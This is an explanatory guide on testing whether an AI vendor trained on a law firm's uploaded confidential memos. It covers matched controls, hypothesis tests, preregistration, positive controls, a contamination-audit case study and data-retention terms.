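**The claim.** *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) separates three questions: whether a developer trained on a particular document, whether it trained on a collection, and which documents in the collection are suspect. The firm's main claim was that the developer had trained on the collection, and it would name individual memos only if that claim succeeded. It tested a different page of the memo that had raised the suspicion.

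A paralegal chose a 25-word passage from each memo without knowing which memos the firm had uploaded. Every passage contained an amount, date or name that only the firm and its client knew. An answer counted as a match if it contained that detail exactly and the rest of the passage with at most three words changed. The passages are longer than Anand's recommended minimum of 15 words.

Each prompt asked the assistant to continue a memo and gave the 30 words before the passage. If those words revealed the confidential detail, the paralegal chose another passage. The firm also ran the prompts through an older open-weight model on its own computer and replaced any passage that this model could complete.

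The vendor still stored the uploaded memos for its search tool, so the assistant might look them up. The firm therefore used a new account with file search turned off and changed the confidential details in the stored copies.

**Controls and samples.** For each uploaded memo, the firm chose three unshared memos by the same team from the same month, with the same kind of confidential detail. This gave 300 sets of four memos. The firm planned 100 independent sessions per memo, or 120,000 in total, in random order. If the assistant has a 3% chance of producing a passage in each session, 100 sessions have a 95% chance of finding it. At 0.1% per session, the chance is 10%.

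*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a more sensitive score, which estimates each word's probability by asking the model for the next word many times. On three commercial models, the method found 42% of members on average at a 5% false-positive rate. However, the test texts came from a successor to WikiMIA, and WikiMIA's members are easy to recognise by date alone. The method also takes 960 requests for a 32-word passage at the paper's lowest setting. The firm rejected it because it sends the vendor nearly the whole passage.

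A memo counted as reproduced if at least one of its 100 answers matched. If the vendor never trained on the uploaded memos and the sets are well matched, then when the assistant reproduces one memo in a set, the probability that it is the uploaded one is 1/4. The firm would claim a leak if the p-value was 0.01 or less. With no reproduced controls, three reproduced uploads would give a p-value of (1/4)³, or 0.016, so the firm would need at least four, which would give 0.004.

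The firm could therefore work out which leaks the test was likely to miss. If each uploaded memo had a 2% chance of appearing at least once in its 100 attempts, and no control appeared, the test would have an 85% chance of succeeding. At 1% per memo, the chance would fall to 35%.

The firm's stopping rule was to finish all the sessions before scoring any answer. Checking the results five times along the way and stopping at the first p-value below 0.01 could have raised its false-positive rate to nearly 5%. The firm would call the result inconclusive if the assistant refused more than a fifth of the prompts in either group. It also added 20 passages from famous public legal texts. If the assistant reproduced fewer than 15 of them, the firm would treat a failure to find the memos as inconclusive.

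### Sealing the plan

Preregistration means writing down the whole plan and locking it before seeing any data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) is a useful guide to what to lock. It fixed its datasets, 11 configurations, decoding settings, rules for reading and excluding answers, and thresholds. It then tested models that didn't exist at registration, so nobody could have tried the analysis on them first.

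The firm can't publish its plan, because the plan contains the memos. It can publish a hash instead, as with a canary record, but the hash needs a date that the vendor will accept. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) hashed its design before the main run but describes that record as self-attested, because only a later record had an external timestamp. The firm gave its hash to a notary, and the vendor's billing records show when the first query arrived.

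Mistakes in the test software are harder to deal with once testing has begun. Under the rules in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), any fix made after a reserved model had run disqualified that model, and the researchers had to start again with another. The firm has only one model to test, so it rehearsed everything on its own computer with invented memos and an open-weight model.

The firm's program also checked the model name returned with every answer and would stop if the name changed, a precaution taken from *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). That study also kept its original plan unchanged if a flaw was found later. The firm would likewise report any correction next to the original analysis.

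### The result

The assistant reproduced eight uploaded memos and one control, all in different sets. The uploaded memos had 61, 38, 22, 15, 9, 6, 4 and 1 matching answers out of 100, and the control had 2. The chance that at least eight of nine reproduced memos would be uploads is

9 × (1/4)⁸ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁹ = 28/262,144 ≈ 0.0001

This is far below 0.01, so the firm could make its main claim. Next it tried to identify individual memos, using conformal p-values from the 900 controls and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% false discovery rate target. Most memos had no matches, so their counts were tied. The firm broke ties by the method it had registered, adding a random fraction between 0 and 1 to each count.

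Seven uploaded memos scored above every control, which gave each a p-value of 1/901, or 0.00111. The limit for the seventh was 7 × 0.05/300, or 0.00117, so the firm could name all seven. The eighth had a p-value of 2/901, or 0.0022, which was above its limit of 0.0013.

The firm did not choose at random which memos to upload, so the vendor could argue that the uploads differed from the controls in some way. A difference in style would probably not explain why the assistant gave a private settlement figure, in nearly the original words, in 61 of 100 sessions. The more serious objection is that the uploaded memos had also leaked somewhere else.

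### How other findings would change the conclusion

Suppose the assistant had reproduced 8 of the 300 uploads and 24 of the 900 controls, again in different sets. Both rates would be 2.7%, with a p-value of 0.57. The firm would have no evidence that the vendor trained on the uploads in particular, even if the eight matches looked striking.

The firm should then read the matches. If the details are standard fees or statutory deadlines, the assistant probably predicted them. If they include random ten-digit case numbers from memos the firm never shared, the controls have leaked too, perhaps through its email provider. That would be a serious finding, but the firm would need a new test to trace the source.

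Suppose the memo with 61 matches had been in a public court file since 2023, and the firm's earlier web search had missed it. The firm removes that memo and its three controls. It must also run the same search for every other reproduced memo, including the control, or it would be applying a stricter rule to one group. Seven reproduced uploads and one reproduced control remain, and the main p-value rises to 25/65,536, or 0.0004, which still supports the claim about the collection.

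Only six uploads now score above every control, each with a p-value of 1/898, or 0.00111. This exceeds the limit for the sixth, 6 × 0.05/299, or 0.00100, so the firm can no longer name any memo. It would have needed about 100 more controls to name those six. A firm that expects to name documents should therefore use more than the minimum number of controls.

Suppose no answer matched any memo. By the 3/n rule, the average probability of a match over the 30,000 answers about uploaded memos is below 0.01%. The probability for any single memo could still be nearly 3%, because each memo had only 100 attempts.

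Results from Banaei and colleagues count against an objection the vendor might raise, that the later training that turned its model into an assistant had erased any trace of the memos. When they put their OLMo 2 models through the developer's full post-training, 89% of the average effect of having trained on a document remained. The timing of a document mattered more, as those from roughly the first sixth of their experiment kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that training stage. If the memos entered training early, the leak could therefore be hard to find even with log-probabilities.

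### Positive controls

The test may also find nothing because it doesn't work. A filter may block long quotations, or the program that compares answers may have a bug. To detect such faults, the tester runs the 20 famous legal passages through the same prompts and match rule as the candidates. These passages are *positive controls*, texts that the model is known to have memorised. If the test finds 18 of the 20, it can detect memorised text, but if it finds none, the firm can't conclude anything about its memos.

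Positive controls also catch problems with the match rule. Suppose the assistant starts every answer with "Certainly, here is the rest of the memo". A rule that compared only the first 25 words of the answer would miss a word-for-word recital. The firm would see zero matches for its memos, but it would also see zero for the US Constitution and know something was wrong.

Famous texts are easy cases, so they don't show that the test would catch a memo that appeared once. For a closer comparison, the firm can train an open-weight model on invented memos, some appearing once and others ten or a hundred times, and run the same test on it. This shows roughly how often a memo must appear for the test to detect it, although the vendor's model may memorise more or less easily.

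### CleanScore, a registered audit

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, ran this kind of audit on public test questions instead of secrets. They tested whether five open models did better on the published wording of a question than on new wordings with the same answer. Better results on the published wording might mean that the models had memorised it. They took 200 questions each from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and had a language model write two new versions of each question. The audit requires only a record of whether each answer was right, although the main science test used log-probabilities to pick the model's answer.

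New wordings can be harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. The researchers therefore included negative controls, which were 60 maths and 40 science questions that had never been public, each also in three versions. They registered a strict rule that the advantage of the published wording had to be distinguishable from zero both on its own and after they subtracted the gap on the controls, with two percentage points allowed for imperfect matching. None of the ten combinations of model and question set passed. The advantage was at most about five points for four of them and at most 21 points for the rest.

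Opoku and Banahene then measured what the audit could have detected. With 200 questions, the smallest advantage that the simple comparison could distinguish from zero on the maths problems was between 3.5 and 5.8 points, depending on the model. In simulations, this comparison detected a ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time. The full rule detected it in only 5% of the maths audits and 11% of the science audits, mainly because there were so few controls. The fact that all ten combinations failed to pass is therefore weak evidence against such an advantage. They recommend at least as many controls as audited questions, and have registered a larger audit with 800 maths questions and 900 controls.

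As positive controls, they trained four small models on the published wording of 100 maths questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording relative to questions they had not leaked, but it also rose by 19 points on unseen rewordings of the same questions. The audit measures only the difference between these two gains, so it missed about three quarters of the effect, with a margin of error from half to all of it. A law firm would have a similar problem if it used paraphrases of its uploaded memos as controls.

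The leak planted for the science questions failed. The researchers trained a model on text that ended with the letter of the correct option, such as "Answer: A." Their scoring program compared the probabilities of the options' full texts and never showed the model any letters, so memorising a letter could not raise its score. Accuracy fell by 18 points on the leaked questions and rose by 4 on the others. The training seemed to have gone well, since the model's loss on the leaked material had dropped sharply. The researchers noticed the failure because they had registered a minimum improvement that the leak had to produce.

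They repeated the experiment with the text of the correct option in place of the letter, and accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 49 points. The audit still missed the leak, because accuracy on the new wordings rose by 51 points. The new wordings changed the question but kept the options, so the memorised answer worked equally well for both. The researchers had promised to run no more science experiments if the first one failed. They disclosed that they had broken this rule and reported both results, so readers can discount the second.

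### Keeping the memos secret during the test

Sending a confidential memo to a vendor as a prompt may disclose it. In the law firm's case, this risk is greater for the controls than for the candidates, because the vendor already has the uploaded memos but has never seen the other 900. If the vendor trains its next model on the prompts, it will also spoil those controls for future tests.

Short prefixes limit how much confidential text the vendor receives, whatever it does with the prompts. The firm sends 30 words of each memo and uses its own computer to compare the answers with the confidential passage. Those 30 words can still reveal that a client has asked about a merger. The firm can replace the client's name with an invented one, although this may make the test less sensitive. It should also avoid asking follow-up questions only about the memos that matched, because that would tell the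 vendor which answers were right.

**No-retention terms** depend on the vendor's promise and usually have exceptions. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer agrees, but by default it may keep prompts for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and customers need its approval for zero retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* requires 30 days of storage for its most capable models, except for customers under the newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards arrangement. Even with zero retention, Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. Thousands of requests to continue confidential legal memos could well trigger those systems.

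Sending the prompts in batches, as a firm with 120,000 of them naturally would, also removes the protection, because neither company's batch service qualifies for zero retention. OpenAI stores batch data until the customer deletes it, and Anthropic stores it for 29 days.

The terms also change quickly. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* contrasted the two companies' policies for business customers. Two weeks later, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from its requirement after customers objected. The firm should save a copy of the terms in force on the day of the test. It should also remember that the attackers in Moore's experiment stole some prompts that carried a zero-retention setting.

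Third-party testing can protect both sides if the vendor cooperates. The vendor gives an independent tester a copy of the model, the firm provides the memos, and the tester runs the model on a computer with no network connection and releases only the scores. This keeps the memos from the vendor and the weights from the firm. The tester can also read log-probabilities. But if the tester only queries the ordinary service, the prompts still reach the vendor, and one more company has copies of the memos.

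The firm should get no-retention terms where it can, but it should use short prefixes either way, since they limit how much text is exposed if somebody breaks those terms. Only the offline test is suitable for memos so sensitive that exposing even 30 words would do harm.

### Wording the findings

A report should state what the tester did, how likely the test was to detect a leak and what remains unknown. Opoku and Banahene warn against quoting a clean result from their audit as proof that a model is uncontaminated. The opposite mistake is to report a p-value of 0.0001 as "99.99% certain". The law firm could word its three possible reports as follows.

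A positive report:

> We tested the assistant on passages from 300 memos that we had uploaded to the vendor and 900 similar memos that we had not. It reproduced passages from eight of the uploaded memos and one of the others. If the vendor had not trained on the uploaded memos and the two groups were otherwise alike, the chance of a result at least this strong would be about 1 in 9,400. We conclude that the model probably learned text from the uploaded memos or from copies of them. We name seven memos, using a method that limits the expected share of wrongly named memos to 5%. We do not know how the text entered the training data.

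An inconclusive report:

> The assistant reproduced none of our memos. It also failed to reproduce 14 of the 20 famous passages we had included to check the test, and our registered plan allowed at most five failures. A filter may have blocked the answers. We draw no conclusion about whether the vendor trained on the memos.

A negative report:

> The assistant reproduced none of the 300 uploaded memos in 30,000 answers, although it reproduced 18 of 20 famous passages. If each uploaded memo had had a 2% chance of appearing at least once in its 100 attempts, our test would have had an 85% chance of detecting a leak. The result does not show that the vendor kept the memos out of its training data, because other prompts might still lead the assistant to reproduce them, and the model may have learned them too weakly for this test to detect.
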